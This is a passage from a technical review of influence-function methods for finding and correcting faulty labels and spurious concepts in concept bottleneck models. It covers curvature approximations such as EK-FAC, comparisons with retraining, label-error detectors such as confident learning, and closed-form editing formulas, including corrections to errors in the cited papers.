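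A small λ cannot offset a strongly negative curvature, so most methods also replace the Hessian H with an approximation. The Hessian is the sum of two matrices, H = G + R. The Gauss–Newton matrix G contains the curvature of the loss as the network's outputs change. R contains the curvature of the outputs as the weights change, multiplied by the error on each example. Dropping R treats the network as linear in its weights near their current values and guarantees that no curvature is negative. This approximation is good when the network fits every training example almost perfectly, because the errors in R are then near zero. It is less accurate for a mislabelled example that the network has not memorised, because the error on that example is large.

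For cross-entropy, G equals the Fisher information matrix, which needs only first derivatives. It is computed by drawing a label for each image from the model's predicted probabilities, taking the gradient *g* for that label, and averaging the products *gg*ᵀ. Grosse and colleagues warn against using the recorded labels, which gives a different matrix with worse properties. However, the formula given by Hu and colleagues, and repeated by Lin and colleagues, uses the recorded labels. This could matter with faulty data, because the gradient is large when the model confidently predicts a different label from the recorded one. A large gradient inflates the apparent curvature in its own direction, which shrinks the correction that the edit is meant to make.

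G is still too large to store, but an edit only needs the product of (G + λI)⁻¹ with one vector *v*, the sum of the relevant gradients. An iterative solver called LiSSA finds it by repeating

*r*ⱼ = *v* + (I − α(G + λI)) *r*ⱼ₋₁, starting from *r*₀ = *v*

and multiplying the final *r* by the step size α. In one dimension, with G + λ = 10, *v* = 1 and α = 0.05, the sequence runs 1, 1.5, 1.75 and settles at 2. Multiplying by 0.05 gives 0.1, which is 1/10 as required. Each step costs at least as much as a gradient computation, and accurate results often take thousands of steps.

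EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) avoids the iteration by giving G a simpler structure. Hu and colleagues use it for their fastest edits. EK-FAC has three stages.

1. Ignore curvature between layers. G becomes a row of separate blocks, one per layer, each with its own inverse. This assumes that a change in one layer's weights does not alter the best values for another's.
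2. Split each block in two. The gradient for a weight is the activation entering it multiplied by the gradient at the unit it feeds. K-FAC, the method without the eigenvalue correction, averages the activation part and the gradient part separately and then combines the averages. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, two matrices of about a million entries replace one of a trillion. This assumes that activations and gradients are independent.
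3. Correct the sizes. EK-FAC keeps the principal directions (eigenvectors) that K-FAC found, but measures the curvature along each one again from actual gradients. Then it adds λ to each value and divides. It assumes that K-FAC got the directions right.

The second assumption can make the curvature estimate wrong. For example, suppose a unit's activation and gradient are both 1 on half of the photographs and both 0 on the rest. The true curvature is the average of the product of their squares, 0.5. K-FAC averages each square separately and multiplies the results, which gives 0.25, so its step is twice as long as it should be. The third stage corrects this error by measuring the true value, 0.5.

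Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025), in *Better Hessians Matter*, measured how much each simplification reduced the accuracy of influence predictions for small networks that classify 8×8 images of handwritten digits. They retrained on random halves of the data, about 5,000 times per setting, and compared the outcomes with the predictions. The predictions were generally most accurate with the full Hessian and became less accurate with each simplification, with K-FAC the least accurate. In networks trained for only 10 epochs (passes through the data), replacing H with G caused 72% of the total loss in accuracy. After 1,000 epochs it caused 5%, while ignoring curvature between layers caused 47%. Every method gave worse estimates for deeper networks. These networks are thousands of times smaller than a typical concept predictor, so the percentages may not apply to one.

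Combining the two approaches can recover some of the lost accuracy. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) uses EK-FAC to speed up an iterative solver, which then removes part of EK-FAC's error. Hong and colleagues report that this improved accuracy across several kinds of network.

### Do the estimates match retraining?

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) reported the best-known negative result on influence estimates in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*. They removed training examples one at a time, trained further from the existing weights, and compared the change in a test loss with the influence estimate. They mainly used rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists have the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated.

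On Iris, a small dataset of flower measurements, the Hessian could be computed exactly. The correlation between the estimated and actual effects of retraining was 0.97 for a network trained with weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and 0.51 without it. Widening the hidden layer from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. Since the Hessian was exact, the low correlations came from the straight-line extrapolation and not from approximating the inverse Hessian.

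On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the estimates were less accurate for larger networks. For the test image with the highest loss, the correlation between the estimates and the results of retraining was 0.87 in a network of 2,600 weights and 0.22 in ResNet-50. Correlations were about 0.6 or more in several networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, but below 0.15 on ImageNet. Most of these figures cover only the training examples with the highest influence scores. In the small MNIST network, correlations dropped sharply for examples with low scores.

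The retraining results were unreliable too. When Basu and colleagues trained their ImageNet model for two more epochs without removing anything, the loss on one test image fell by 0.679. A change of that size can easily hide the effect of removing one photograph from 1.2 million. *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) re-examined the validation procedures and, according to Hong and colleagues, attributed part of the apparent fragility to the design of the evaluation.

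*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) trained small networks on data about concrete many times, with different random starts and data orders. The predicted effect of removing one example had a correlation near zero with the difference between single runs with and without it. Averaging over many runs revealed a real effect, which the predictions matched well. The predictions came from a related method that differentiates through the training steps, so this does not show that the standard formula works. But it does mean that a single retrained model is a noisy standard for judging any small edit.

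Bae and colleagues argued that influence functions answer a different question from the one people had been asking. They split the gap between estimate and retraining into five parts:

- Retraining starts from random weights, whereas the estimate starts from the trained ones.
- Damping holds the new weights close to the old.
- The original model had not finished training, so retraining also changes it in ways unrelated to the removed example.
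- The formula extends a straight line where the true response curves.
- The solver computes the inverse only approximately.

In logistic regression, a linear classifier, all five were small. In neural networks the first three dominated, and none of them is a calculation error. Bae and colleagues therefore defined the quantity that the formula does approximate, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). For the removal of example *m*, it is the θ that minimises

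(1/N) Σᵢ D(*u*ᵢ(θ), *u*ᵢ(θ̂)) − (1/N) ℓₘ(θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θ̂‖²

Here *u*ᵢ(θ) is the network's output for training image *i*, and D measures how far that output has moved from its present value. The first term keeps the predictions steady, the second raises the loss on the removed example, and the third keeps the weights close to their original values.

They then removed random MNIST examples one at a time and correlated the estimated change in test loss with three alternatives (1 is a perfect straight-line match):

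| Network | Retrained from scratch | Retrained from current weights | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions are not inherently fragile. Their defence is reasonable for finding mislabelled examples but less helpful for correcting a model. Someone who corrects bad concept labels wants the model that clean labels would have produced, whereas the PBRF keeps predictions close to those of the model trained on the bad labels. If the bad labels distorted only a few predictions, the difference may be slight. If they distorted many, even an accurate estimate of the PBRF will probably correct too little. This is less of a concern for the label predictor, since a regularised linear classifier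 is the case where all five gaps were small.

### Estimates for larger models

Grosse and colleagues scaled the method up to language models with 52 billion weights. On smaller networks and an 810-million-weight language model, EK-FAC agreed with the PBRF about as well as LiSSA did and was much faster over several queries. Both matched the PBRF better than a plain comparison of gradients, which ignores curvature. They did not compare the estimates with retraining, which would have taken too much computation, and they left open how well the PBRF describes real training. They also found that influence is, on average, spread roughly evenly across a model's layers, so calculations that use only the last layer, a common shortcut, can miss much of a training example's effect.

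Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) retrained a model in *Under the Influence*. They removed the sentences with a particular grammatical pattern from the training text, trained a second model on the rest, and kept the test questions that only the first model got right. An influence function should therefore rank the removed sentences high as sources of the first model's ability to answer those questions. The models were small by current standards and were trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens (word pieces) of text.

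On average, the removed sentences scored higher than the rest. But among the ten top-ranked sentences for each question, the share with the right pattern varied widely, from at most 30% for reflexives such as "himself" to as much as 86% for phrases such as "there are few cars". For facts, at most 35% of the top ten mentioned both things the fact connects. With a standard keyword search, the share for reflexives was 100%. Many of the other top-ranked sentences were still indirectly relevant, such as "the boy hurt his knee" for "the boy hurt himself". Even so, deleting everything near the top of such a list would remove a good deal of sound data.

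Of the three methods Sindlinger and colleagues tested on language models, K-FAC was the most consistent and the one that ignored curvature was the weakest, which fits Hong and colleagues' finding that better curvature approximations help. Sindlinger and colleagues saw no clear benefit from the eigenvalue correction and left it out, but in Hong and colleagues' digit networks it removed the largest share of the curvature error in most settings. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the language-model study used compressed gradients and tested retrieval instead of predicted changes.

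### Correcting many examples at once

Bad labels tend to arrive in groups, for example from one careless annotator or one faulty import. Koh, Ang and colleagues tested estimates of the effect of removing groups of training examples, using logistic regression on five datasets, including hospital records, spam and images. For each dataset they built 1,700 groups, ranging from 0.25% to 25% of the training data, and chose most of them to be similar examples whose removal would change the model a lot. The estimated effects had rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99 with those measured by actual retraining, but their sizes were often far off, and usually too small.

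The ten-label example has the same bias, and their analysis shows when it becomes severe. If the *k* removed examples are identical, the Newton approximation equals the influence estimate divided by 1 − *kh*, where *h* measures how strongly an example determines the model's prediction for it. In the ten-label case *h* is 1/10, so for three removals the Newton approximation corrects the estimated change from 0.18 to 0.18/0.7 = 0.257, the true value. The correction is largest when few similar examples remain. Deleting photographs of a rare plumage would therefore produce a worse influence estimate than deleting the same number of photographs of ordinary crows.

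Good rankings are not guaranteed either. On artificial data, Koh, Ang and colleagues constructed groups for which the influence estimate and the Newton approximation had opposite signs, but they found nothing so extreme in real data. For language data written by crowdworkers, again with a linear model, the estimated and actual effects of removing each worker's examples had a rank correlation of 0.77 to 0.86.

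*Rescaled Influence Functions* (2025) partly corrects this error using little compute. It updates the curvature for each removed example separately and adds up the resulting steps. In the ten-label case, each removal lowers the estimate by 0.6/9 instead of 0.6/10, so removing three gives 0.20. This is better than 0.22 but still well above 0.143, because each step ignores the other two removals. The improvement should be larger in models with many weights per example, where a single example can have a large *h*.

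Deep networks introduce further errors beyond this one. When Bae and colleagues removed larger shares of the data from a small MNIST network, the straight-line error rose sharply, and so did the gap between retraining from the trained weights and retraining from random ones. Recent work has responded partly by changing what the estimates are compared with. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that the original form of influence functions performs poorly in practice and presents the PBRF as the better-founded version. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) tests its group estimates against the PBRF rather than against retraining. A method can match the PBRF well and still produce a model quite unlike the one that retraining on corrected data would give.

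## Finding the faulty labels and concepts

Even with a perfect influence estimate, we still need to know which photographs have a wrong class label, which concept entries are wrong, or which concepts to delete. Several methods find wrong class labels automatically, and they work fairly well when the errors are random. They are less reliable on the mistakes people actually make, and few researchers have tried them on the concept labels of a CBM. Finding spurious concepts still depends mostly on someone who knows the subject.

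### Confident learning

Confident learning compares each recorded label with the prediction of a model that never trained on it. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, split the data into four parts and predicted each part with a model trained on the other three. The method needs only these probabilities and the recorded labels, so it works with any classifier. Here is an invented example with eight photographs:

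| Photograph | Recorded label | Probability of "crow" | Probability of "gull" | Confident class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | crow | 0.9 | 0.1 | crow |
| 2 | crow | 0.9 | 0.1 | crow |
| 3 | crow | 0.8 | 0.2 | crow |
| 4 | crow | 0.2 | 0.8 | **gull** |
| 5 | gull | 0.2 | 0.8 | gull |
| 6 | gull | 0.3 | 0.7 | gull |
| 7 | gull | 0.6 | 0.4 | none |
| 8 | gull | 0.9 | 0.1 | **crow** |

Each class has its own threshold, which is the average probability the model gives that class across the photographs recorded as that class. The threshold for "crow" is (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.2)/4 = 0.70, and the threshold for "gull" is 0.50. A photograph confidently belongs to a class if its probability for that class reaches the threshold. If it reaches the threshold for several classes, the method picks the one with the highest probability. The method flags photographs 4 and 8 because their confident class differs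 from the recorded one. It doesn't flag photograph 7, even though "crow" is its most probable class, because its probability of 0.6 is below the "crow" threshold.

Counting the photographs gives a confusion matrix:

| | Confidently crow | Confidently gull |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled "crow" | 3 | 1 |
| Labelled "gull" | 1 | 2 |

To estimate the error rate, the method scales the counts in each row so that they add up to the number of photographs with that label. The "gull" row counts only three of the four photographs labelled "gull", so its one error becomes 1.33. The estimate is therefore 2.33 errors in eight labels, or 29%.

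Northcutt and colleagues prove that the method finds every error under certain conditions, even if the model's probabilities are somewhat inaccurate. One condition is that the chance of a mistake depends only on the true class. Real annotation doesn't meet this condition, because people mislabel a crow in fog more often than a crow in sunlight.

On CIFAR-10, Northcutt and colleagues switched 20% of the labels and found 86–88% of the errors (the recall), and 67–70% of the labels they flagged were wrong (the precision). With 40% switched, recall was 84–91% and precision 77–78%. They had no true labels for ImageNet, so they checked 500 flagged images by hand. Only 58% had a problem, including images with several objects and classes with overlapping definitions.

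### Ranking by loss and by self-influence

A simpler approach sorts the training examples by loss, which is high when the model gives the recorded label a low probability. A person then checks the examples, starting with those with the highest loss. Self-influence ranking instead sorts them by how much the loss on each example would rise if that example were left out of training. Mislabelled examples tend to rank high because few other examples support the wrong label, so the model's fit to that label depends mainly on the example itself.

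*Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) tested whether self-influence helps find wrong labels. Koh and Liang flipped 10% of the labels in a set of 4,147 emails, trained a linear spam filter, and simulated a person checking the emails in ranked order and correcting wrong labels. Checking in order of self-influence repaired the data with fewer checks than ranking by loss or checking at random.

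Results for neural networks vary widely. On a tenth of MNIST with 10% of labels randomised, Bae and colleagues found over 80% of the errors by checking 20% of the examples. In a CIFAR-10 test in *The Mirrored Influence Hypothesis* (2024), finding that share of the errors with influence functions required checking 75% of the examples. TracIn, the method of *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (2020), adds up self-influence over copies of the model saved during training. In *f-INE* (2025), it did slightly better than influence functions on MNIST.

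One reason for the poor results is that a network eventually memorises its wrong labels. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, point out that the gradient for an example contains the factor 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability of the recorded label. As training pushes *p* towards 1, the loss, the gradient and the self-influence all shrink, whether the label is right or wrong. They trained image models on CIFAR-10 with human labels, 40% of which were wrong, until the models reproduced at least 99% of the errors. A wrong label then ranked above a right one only 73–76% of the time under any of these three scores, compared with 50% for guessing.

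Li and colleagues therefore look at the gradient's pattern, meaning which weights the example would change most, rather than its size. They compare this pattern with the average for each class, relabel the example as the closest other class, and flag it if the new label fits better. The resulting scores put the wrong label first 94–96% of the time. Averaged over 11 noisy datasets, this test had a precision of 94%, compared with 85% for confident learning. Confident learning probably found more of the errors, since it flagged 93% as many examples as there were errors, compared with 74% for the new test. But it needed four extra training runs, which took about 23 minutes, while the new test took 14 seconds for 5,000 images.

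Wrong labels are much easier to find with a copy of the model from early in training. After two passes through CIFAR-10, counting the labels that differed from the model's predictions estimated the error rate to within three percentage points. After 40 passes, the same count gave an estimate of at most 1.9%, even when 58% of the labels were wrong. It is therefore useful to save an early copy if you expect to check labels later.

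### Comparisons on other data

Kröber, Hoxha and Roscher (2026), in *An assessment of data-centric methods for label noise identification*, compared three detectors on two sets of land-use images taken from above. Confident learning was one. Area under the margin measures how far the recorded class leads its strongest rival, averaged over training. TopoFilter keeps examples that form dense clusters with others of the same label in the network's hidden layer. The researchers changed 10% to 70% of the labels in three different patterns, which gave 24 settings. Precision and recall ranged from about 0.4 to 1. The table counts the settings in which each detector came first or last:

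| | TopoFilter | Area under the margin | Confident learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best precision | 12 | 7 | 5 |
| Best recall | 13 | 11 | 0 |
| Worst recall | 1 | 0 | 23 |
| Best estimate of the error rate | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| Best accuracy after cleaning and retraining | 11 | 9 | 4 |
| Worst accuracy after cleaning and retraining | 9 | 8 | 7 |

Confident learning estimated the number of wrong labels most accurately but missed more of them than the other two detectors. All three did worse when the errors were concentrated between a few pairs of classes than when they were spread evenly.

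Human labelling errors tend to be concentrated. CIFAR-100 groups its 100 classes into broader families, and Li and colleagues recovered 54% of the human errors that crossed families but only 28% of those within a family. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) reports that the errors confident learning found in CIFAR-10 did not match those that people recognised.

Some labels can't be judged right or wrong until someone defines the classes. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, had to write criteria for each category of a standard document collection because the original release had none. They then reviewed all 400,000 scanned pages and judged about 10.5% of the labels wrong, ranging from 1.5% for résumés to 31.3% for letters. Concepts such as "curved beak" also need definitions before their annotations can be checked.

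### From class labels to concept labels

A concept label is usually yes or no, so confident learning can run on each concept separately. *Identifying Incorrect Annotations in Multi-Label Classification Data* (Thyagarajan, Snorrason and colleagues, 2022) does this for images with several tags and flags an image if any of its tags looks wrong.

They also ranked the images, since a reviewer can check all of an image's tags at once. Each tag's score is the probability that the model gives to the recorded answer. The image's score is a weighted average in which the lowest tag score counts for 80%, the next lowest for 16%, and so on. An image with tag scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 gets 0.26, while one with 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 gets 0.13 and is reviewed sooner.

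The researchers tried this on five CelebA tags, including eyeglasses and necklaces. Of the 100 images ranked most suspect, 67 had a wrong tag, compared with 15 of 100 chosen at random. This result is encouraging for CBMs, which often use CelebA attributes as concepts. But the check covered only the top of the list, so it does not show how many of the estimated 30,000 mislabelled images the ranking would find.

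CUB is harder because it has 112 concepts per photograph. If a detector wrongly flagged 1% of the correct entries, about 68% of perfectly labelled photographs would have at least one flag (1 − 0.99¹¹²). In object detection, which also has many labels per image, the loss-based method in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) reached only 18.9% precision and 41.5% recall.

Confident learning has very little margin for error when a concept is rare. In the earlier example, 50 of 1,000 photographs show a feature and 20% of the labels are flipped. Suppose an ideal model gives "absent" a probability of 0.8 when the feature is missing and 0.2 when it is there. The threshold for "absent" is the average of this probability over the 770 photographs with that label, (760 × 0.8 + 10 × 0.2)/770 = 0.792. The 190 photographs wrongly marked "present" score 0.8, so confident learning catches them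 all, but by only 0.008. Small random errors in the probabilities would make it miss many of them. If half the photographs showed the feature, the margin would be 0.12.

*Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* (2022) found that error rates varied greatly between attributes, and between the "true" and "false" labels of the same attribute. A hand-checked sample should therefore include both "true" and "false" labels for every concept. A random sample would contain few "true" labels for a rare concept.

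None of these detectors is likely to find a mistake that follows a consistent rule. If CUB's majority vote gets a concept wrong for a species, a model trained on three-quarters of the data will repeat the error on the rest, so its predictions will match the wrong labels. Saralajew and colleagues compared the voted labels with the original annotations of each photograph, which can reveal such errors.

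Little work has been done on detecting annotation errors in CBMs specifically. Park and colleagues changed the training to tolerate such errors, as did Penaloza and colleagues. Lin and colleagues removed errors that they had added themselves, and they also suggest using test examples that repeatedly need correction as new training data. Those examples show where the concept predictor *g* is weak, but not which training labels caused the weakness.

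### Inspecting concepts for spurious ones

Label-error detectors cannot find a spurious concept, because the examples that contain it may all be labelled correctly. A person has to judge whether the concept is a sound reason for the prediction.

A linear label predictor *f* makes this easier because its weights can be inspected. In the toy model of crows and gulls, water in the background moves the gap between the two classes by 5 points, while black wings and webbed feet move it by 4 each. Anyone who knows birds would question why water counts for more than either feature. But weights can mislead. A weight of 10 matters little if the concept's score never exceeds 0.1. If the concept list also contains "waves" and "sand", *f* may divide the weight among these and "water", so that none of them stands out. Adding up the weights of related concepts helps with this.

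A reviewer can also read through the list of concepts and mark each one that is not part of the bird. For a list of thousands, a language model could do a first pass by judging whether a gull would still be a gull without each concept. However, this checks only the concept's name, and its score may track something other than what the name describes. If the same language model wrote the list, as in label-free CBMs, it may also approve its own bad suggestions.

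The reviewer should look at the photographs with the highest scores for each concept, or at the stored patches in a prototype model. If the top images for "webbed feet" show water and no feet, the name is wrong. To test whether a suspect concept is harmful, the reviewer can measure accuracy on photographs that show the concept without its usual class, or the class without the concept, such as crows on a beach.

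### When nobody suspects the spurious signal

All of this is harder if the spurious signal is not on the list. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations of ordinary image networks reveal such signals. Using hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, they gave the training images of one class a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They counted a model as flawed if adding the signal to other images moved more than 85% of them into that class.

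They then tried three kinds of explanation. The first highlights the pixels that matter most to a prediction. The second, called TCAV, measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user names. The third uses influence functions to list the most influential training images. Pixel highlighting and TCAV could reveal the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them directly, but both struggled with the blur. On images without the signal, the explanations did not clearly show that a model was flawed. Pixel highlighting also often marked the tag in models that did not use it.

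Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. The answers ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The medians were:

| Explanation shown | Sound model, no warning | Flawed model, no warning | Flawed model, warned about possible signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Highlighted pixels | 4 | 3 | 3 |
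| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 |

When people had no warning, highlighted pixels and TCAV lowered their rating of the flawed model from 4 to 3, the middle of the scale. Only people who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the model.

A CBM has an advantage here because it displays "water in the background" as a concept even if no one suspects it. It loses this advantage when the signal lies inside *g*, as in Koh and colleagues' test with swapped backgrounds.

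### Why an influential concept may be the spurious one

Influence functions can also rank whole concepts by the estimated effect of deleting each one on the model. Hu and colleagues ranked the CUB concepts this way, then deleted up to ten from either end of the ranking. Deleting the ten most influential lowered the F1 score by more than 0.025, while deleting the ten least influential changed it by less than 0.005. Retraining without the same concepts gave F1 scores within 0.005 of the edited model's, so the ranking identifies the concepts the model relies on.

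Lin and colleagues report the same experiment and describe the low-influence result as "noise identification", which they suggest keeps the model from relying too much on spurious features. This does not follow, because removing a concept that the model relies on heavily will change the model a lot. If most gulls and few crows appear over water, "water in the background" will probably rank near the top for influence, and deleting it may well lower the F1 score on ordinary test photographs. The benefit of deleting it appears only on a test set where the background does not predict the species. CUB's test photographs come from the same collection as its training photographs, so they are unlikely to show this benefit.

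A concept with low influence may still be useful. If two concepts carry the same information, each may seem unimportant because the model can rely on the other. Bad labels may also have reduced a useful concept's weight, as happened to "grey back" in Park and colleagues' experiment with 40% of labels flipped. In that case the labels should be corrected, because deleting the concept would make the loss permanent. The ranking is still useful for deciding what to review first. Reviewers should start with the most influential concepts, since an unsound one among them does the most harm.

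### False alarms

Detectors flag unusual examples as well as mislabelled ones. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) notes that both outliers and mislabelled examples typically have high self-influence. A correctly labelled young gull with brown plumage may therefore rank as high as a crow labelled "gull".

Flagging correct labels as errors is especially harmful when the model has learned a spurious concept. A model that relies on the background will confidently classify a waterbird on land as a landbird, so confident learning may flag the correct label. Suppose that 950 of 1,000 waterbird photographs show water and the other 50 show land. If an automatic cleaner deletes 40 of those 50, the share with water rises from 95% to 99%. This strengthens the spurious correlation and removes most of the examples that could have corrected the model. Relabelling the 40 photographs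 as landbirds would do even more harm than deleting them.

False alarms can outnumber real errors when errors are rare. On CIFAR-100 with its original labels, which Li and colleagues treated as free of errors, confident learning flagged 4.6% of the examples, and their own test flagged 1.0%. At the same false-alarm rate, confident learning would flag about 450 correct labels in a set of 10,000 where 200 were wrong. Even if it also found 180 of the errors, fewer than three flags in ten would be right.

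Deleting flagged examples can still raise average accuracy. When Li and colleagues retrained without them, accuracy rose in all 22 noisy settings, by an average of 11.5 percentage points. In Kröber and colleagues' land-use tests, deletion raised accuracy by an average of 2.6 points when 10% of the labels were wrong and 15.5 points when half were. When 70% were wrong, TopoFilter and area under the margin sometimes deleted more than 90% of the training set, and accuracy could fall below that of a model trained on the uncleaned data. These accuracies are averaged over all test images, so they can hide losses on rare groups such as waterbirds on land.

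Having a person check each flag before anything changes avoids most of this harm. Automatic relabelling is a poor substitute. Li and colleagues' test gave the correct replacement for between 39% and 93% of the wrong labels, depending on the dataset, with a median of 73%.

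## Correcting concept labels and deleting bad samples

Once a reviewer has found the bad entries, a closed-form edit can correct or delete them in under 1% of the time that retraining takes. Hu and colleagues (ICML 2025) found that edited models scored almost the same as retrained ones. Lin and colleagues, a team with many of the same members, extended the method in 2026 to cover new training data. However, most of their tests changed so few labels that an unedited model might have scored just as well. In the most useful test, Lin and colleagues added errors to CUB, a set of bird photographs, and then edited them out, but they knew in advance where every error was.

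### Correcting a concept label

Suppose that a reviewer finds 50 crows with "black wing" wrongly marked absent. The first step edits the concept predictor *g* with the influence formula for a changed label:

*ḡ* = *g* − H_g⁻¹ Σ (∇ℓ_new − ∇ℓ_old)

Here *ḡ* is the edited predictor, H_g is the Hessian of the concept loss, ∇ℓ is the gradient for one label, and the sum runs over the 50 corrected entries.

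This step alone is not enough, because it also shifts the scores of thousands of other birds, and *f* learned its weights from the old scores.

To illustrate the problem with a toy model, suppose that *f* multiplies the "black wing" score by a single weight *w*, and that the output should be 1 for a crow and 0 for a gull. The old *g* gives every crow a score of 0.8 and every gull a score of 0, so training with a squared loss gives *w* = 1.25. An edit to *g* then raises the crows' scores to 0.9.

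| | Weight *w* | Output for a crow |
|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| After editing *g* only | 1.25 | 1.13 |
| After the closed-form edit of *f* | 1.07 | 0.97 |
| After refitting *f* | 1.11 | 1.00 |

The second step therefore adapts *f* to the new scores:

*f̄* = *f* − H_f⁻¹ Σᵢ [∇ℓᵢ(*f*; *ḡ*) − ∇ℓᵢ(*f*; *g*)]

The term ∇ℓᵢ(*f*; *g*) is the gradient of the label loss on photograph *i*, with respect to the weights of *f*, when *g* supplies the concept scores. The sum runs over the whole training set because any photograph's scores may have changed. The gradients for the old scores add up to zero because *f* minimized the loss on those scores, so only the gradients for the new scores remain.

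For each crow in the toy model, the new gradient is (1.25 × 0.9 − 1) × 0.9 = 0.1125. The formula divides it by the curvature at the old scores, 0.8² = 0.64, and lowers *w* by 0.176, which is slightly too much. Dividing by the curvature at the new scores, 0.9² = 0.81, would give exactly the refitted weight of 1.11.

Hu and colleagues use the EK-FAC approximation only for *g*, which has too many weights for an exact Hessian. The label predictor *f* is a single linear layer, so they can compute its Hessian directly. In an appendix, they say that for *f*, "direct retraining is more practical and accurate" than an influence estimate. This suggests a better procedure than their second step. An operator can edit *g* in closed form, run it once over the training photographs, and refit *f* on the resulting scores. This takes little extra computation, because the closed-form edit of *f* needs those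 scores anyway. Neither paper tests this combination in its main experiments.

### Deleting a training example

Deleting an example changes the model in three ways. The example disappears from the concept loss and from the label loss, and the change in *g* then alters the scores of every example that remains. The edit has a part for each:

1. Remove the example from *g*: *ḡ* = *g* + H_g⁻¹ Σ_removed ∇ℓ_C
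2. Remove it from *f*, still using the old scores: *f** = *f* + H_f⁻¹ Σ_removed ∇ℓᵣ(*f*; *g*)
3. Adapt *f** to the new scores: *f̄* = *f** − H_f*⁻¹ Σ_kept [∇ℓᵢ(*f**; *ḡ*) − ∇ℓᵢ(*f**; *g*)]

The symbol ∇ℓ_C stands for the gradient of the example's concept loss, added up over all its concepts.

Anyone who implements part 2 should check its sign. In the main text of their preprint, Hu and colleagues add a sum over the kept examples instead of the removed ones. At the trained weights, the gradients of all the examples add up to zero, so the kept examples' sum is the negative of the removed examples' sum. The kept examples' sum should therefore be subtracted, because adding it moves *f* in the wrong direction.

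In the earlier example, four of ten photographs are labelled "black wing" and the model is one number, 0.40. Suppose we are removing one of the four positive examples. Its slope is −0.6, and the slopes of the other nine add up to 0.6. The correct formula gives 0.40 − 0.6/10 = 0.34, close to the true 0.333. The formula in the preprint's main text gives 0.46, which is the estimate for counting the bad example twice instead of deleting it.

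The mistake is probably only in the write-up. The preprint's appendix derives the sum over removed examples, and Lin and colleagues print that version in their main text. In the published version, Hu and colleagues still sum over the kept examples in the theorem and the removed ones in the appendix, so the appendix is safer to follow. Cross-entropy takes the logarithm of the prediction, but both papers also write the concept loss as the prediction times the logarithm of the recorded label, which is undefined for a label of 0.

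Part 3 could be more accurate, with no extra computation, if it left out its second gradient sum, the one with the old scores. That sum would be zero if part 2 had found the exact minimum, so subtracting it preserves whatever error part 2 left behind. Without it, part 3 is an ordinary Newton step towards the retrained *f*, which corrects that error too. In the ten-photograph example, the nine remaining slopes at 0.34 add up to 0.06. Dividing this by their curvature of 9 and subtracting the result from 0.34 gives 0.333, the exact answer.

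### Adding new examples

To add new examples, Lin and colleagues reverse the signs in parts 1 and 2 and extend the sum in part 3 to cover old and new examples. They present this as a way to avoid reprocessing the old data. It avoids training on that data again, but part 3 still needs the scores of every old photograph from both versions of *g*.

To test it, they trained models on 90% of the training data and then edited them to add the other 10%. On CUB, the edited model reached an F1 score of 0.7967, against 0.7987 for a model retrained on everything. On OAI, the set of knee X-rays, the scores were 0.8806 and 0.8801, respectively. The results table has no scores from before the edit, so it does not show how much the added data improved the models.

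### A guarantee weaker than doing nothing

Hu and colleagues prove a bound on how far the edited *g* can be from the retrained one. The proof assumes a convex loss, which a deep network does not have, and contains a mistake that makes the bound very loose.

The proof compares the influence estimate with the Newton approximation, which uses the updated curvature. The gap between them depends on the difference between the two inverse Hessians, but the proof adds the inverses where it should subtract them. In the ten-photograph example, the curvatures are 10 and 9, so the error from removing one positive is 0.6 × (1/9 − 1/10) = 0.007. Adding the inverses gives a limit of 0.127, which is larger than the 0.067 error from leaving the model unedited.

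More generally, under the theorem's assumptions, a standard argument gives a tighter bound for the unedited model than the theorem gives for the edited one. So the theorem, though true, is no reason to prefer editing the model to leaving it unchanged.

Hu and colleagues also conclude from the bound that stronger regularisation makes the edit more accurate, as measured against a model retrained under the same stronger penalty. A strong penalty shrinks both models' weights towards zero, so they end up close together whether or not the edit has repaired anything.

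### Speed and accuracy

In the main tests, Hu and colleagues picked 3% of the training examples at random. They either changed one concept label in each or deleted the examples, and compared two versions of the edit against full retraining. The plain version uses the Hessian directly, and the faster one uses EK-FAC.

| Edit | F1, retrained | F1, plain edit | F1, EK-FAC edit | Retraining, minutes | EK-FAC edit, minutes |
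|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change concept labels, OAI | 0.8825 | 0.8639 | 0.8808 | 297.77 | 2.36 |
| Change concept labels, CUB | 0.7971 | 0.7699 | 0.7963 | 85.56 | 0.65 |
| Change concept labels, CelebA | 0.3827 | 0.3561 | 0.3845 | 304.71 | 2.49 |
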